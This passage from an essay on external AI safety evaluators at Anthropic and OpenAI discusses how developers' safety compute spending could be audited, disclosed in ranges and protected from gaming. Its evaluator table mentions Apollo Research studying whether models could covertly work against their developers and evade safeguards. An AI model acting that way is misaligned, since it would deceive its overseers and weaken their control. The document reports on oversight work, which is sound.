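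Anthropic has so far gone further, admitting a six-member METR team in October with roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

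OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November that let four evaluators see some of the resources its researchers use, including models at various stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give the evaluators much less access than employees have. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

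| Evaluator | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model designs |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
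| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The descriptions of this access in NDTV, UA.News and Mowshowitz's article do not mention budgets, staff numbers or requests for compute. METR may still be able to see some of these at Anthropic. The company gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it is giving evaluators deep access instead. It is less clear whether METR could add up the compute used for safety and publish the total.

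OpenAI's arrangement is further from what a spending check would need. According to Mowshowitz, none of its four assessments examines whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have worked out how outsiders could review a developer's compliance with its safety framework, as GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's rules bar Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would matter particularly for refused requests. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that managers had refused her 18 units of compute. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. With a written record of requests, Apollo could establish the refusal independently,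 provided OpenAI gave it access to the record.

Extending these agreements to spending would fit Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators set out to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. The claim "Alignment research used 15 units last quarter" is much easier to test than "our models are unlikely to deceive us".

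Capacity is a bigger problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that big banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If they also had to check spending, they would need more people, or accountants to review the payroll and invoices.

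The evaluators are also not fully independent while developers choose them. A developer unhappy with a report on its spending could pick a different evaluator the next year, so it would be safer for a regulator to appoint the evaluator, or at least to approve any change.

METR's earlier experience shows why access to records matters more than a list of questions. For a report on risks at four leading developers, its staff had to write questions that were obviously connected to misalignment. A METR employee wrote on Planned Obsolescence that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and that the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. A question about safety budgets might not have qualified, because its link to misalignment is indirect.

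### Trade secrets

Anthropic's claim that compute information is commercially sensitive is partly justified, because a rival that learned how much compute went into a particular training run could estimate how strong the next model would be. That is a reason to withhold details of training runs, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety's share of all compute, since Anthropic has already published an estimate of safety's share of its research compute.

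A company that doesn't want to disclose exact amounts could publish ranges, but the right width depends on the line item. If the model developer reported its total safety share only as "15 to 20 percent", both years would look the same. A five-point range would also hide the cut in alignment research from 3 to 1.5 percent of compute, while one-point ranges would reveal it.

A company could also set each line's starting level at 100 and publish only the changes. Alignment research would fall to 50, tests and monitoring would stay at 100, and the safety part of mixed training would rise to 120. Readers would see the cut without learning how many chips the company owned. The company would have to do this carefully, because several ratios together can reveal an amount that none of them reveals alone. For example, OpenAI's percentages for its Astra models were enough to work out those models'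 share of the compute it analysed.

A developer could give the full figures to a regulator in confidence and publish only the ranges. The regulator could then ask about a spending cut before it affected any released model. The public would still have to trust the regulator to understand the figures and act on them. An outside evaluator could reduce that problem by confirming that the public version was a fair summary of the confidential one. METR (2025) did something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. It found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

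Anthropic could also report in confidence to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can elect most of its board. This would be easy to arrange but would add little for outsiders. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, and he reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

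Secrets shared with evaluators can be stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to a list of its posts. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a checker that held several developers' compute records would be a more attractive target. Examining the records on the developers' own computers and taking away only the results would be safer.

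### Cost

The direct cost seems small next to what developers spend. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months to pay for all its planned work, which includes much more than checking one company. That is about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. If 200 engineers each spent ten minutes a week recording their time, the total would be about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job.

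Estimating the safety part of mixed training would cost more, since a company would have to train small models with and without that part. The company could do this once a year for its largest runs and write "not known" for the rest. Smaller developers could reasonably publish only the compute and staff columns.

### Aiming at the number

A published figure gives managers a reason to improve it, whether or not the change makes anyone safer. Monitoring is the most tempting spending line to inflate, because it is large and a company can increase it by running an inefficient monitor. Conversely, if the model developer found a way to monitor the same work with half the compute, its safety share would fall from 16.5 to 11.5 percent, although nothing had become less safe.

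If a developer published the amount of work it monitors alongside its monitoring costs, readers could see whether costs had fallen while coverage stayed the same, or risen without covering anything new. Alignment research has no similar measure, because a cheaper experiment may be clever or trivial. Outside evaluators would have to read a sample of the research and judge it.

Managers will also have less reason to distort the figure if nobody sets a target for it. If the law required at least 15 percent, for example, a company at 14 percent would have a strong reason to reclassify one project as safety work. A company that only has to publish its share gains much less by doing so, though it may still want to impress investors or recruits.

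### Penalties for honest counting

The first companies to publish figures risk an unfair comparison. In its first year, the model developer could have reported 5 percent by counting only research and tests, or 40 percent by adding monitoring and all its mixed training. If two companies did identical work and each chose a different method, the one with the narrower count would look one-eighth as committed to safety. It would then have a reason to count more generously next time or stop publishing. This may be one reason developers refused to give the Bloomberg columnist any staff figures.

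A shared list of activities would remove most of the difference, because both companies would report 5 percent for research and tests and show monitoring and mixed training separately. Until such a list exists, readers can safely compare a company's figures with its own earlier figures, but not with those of its rivals.

Regulators could help by punishing companies for false records rather than for devoting a small share of spending to safety. A company that finds it has counted a capability project as alignment research should be able to correct its figures without a penalty if it promptly reports and explains the mistake. If corrections brought fines, a manager who found such a mistake would have a strong incentive not to report it.
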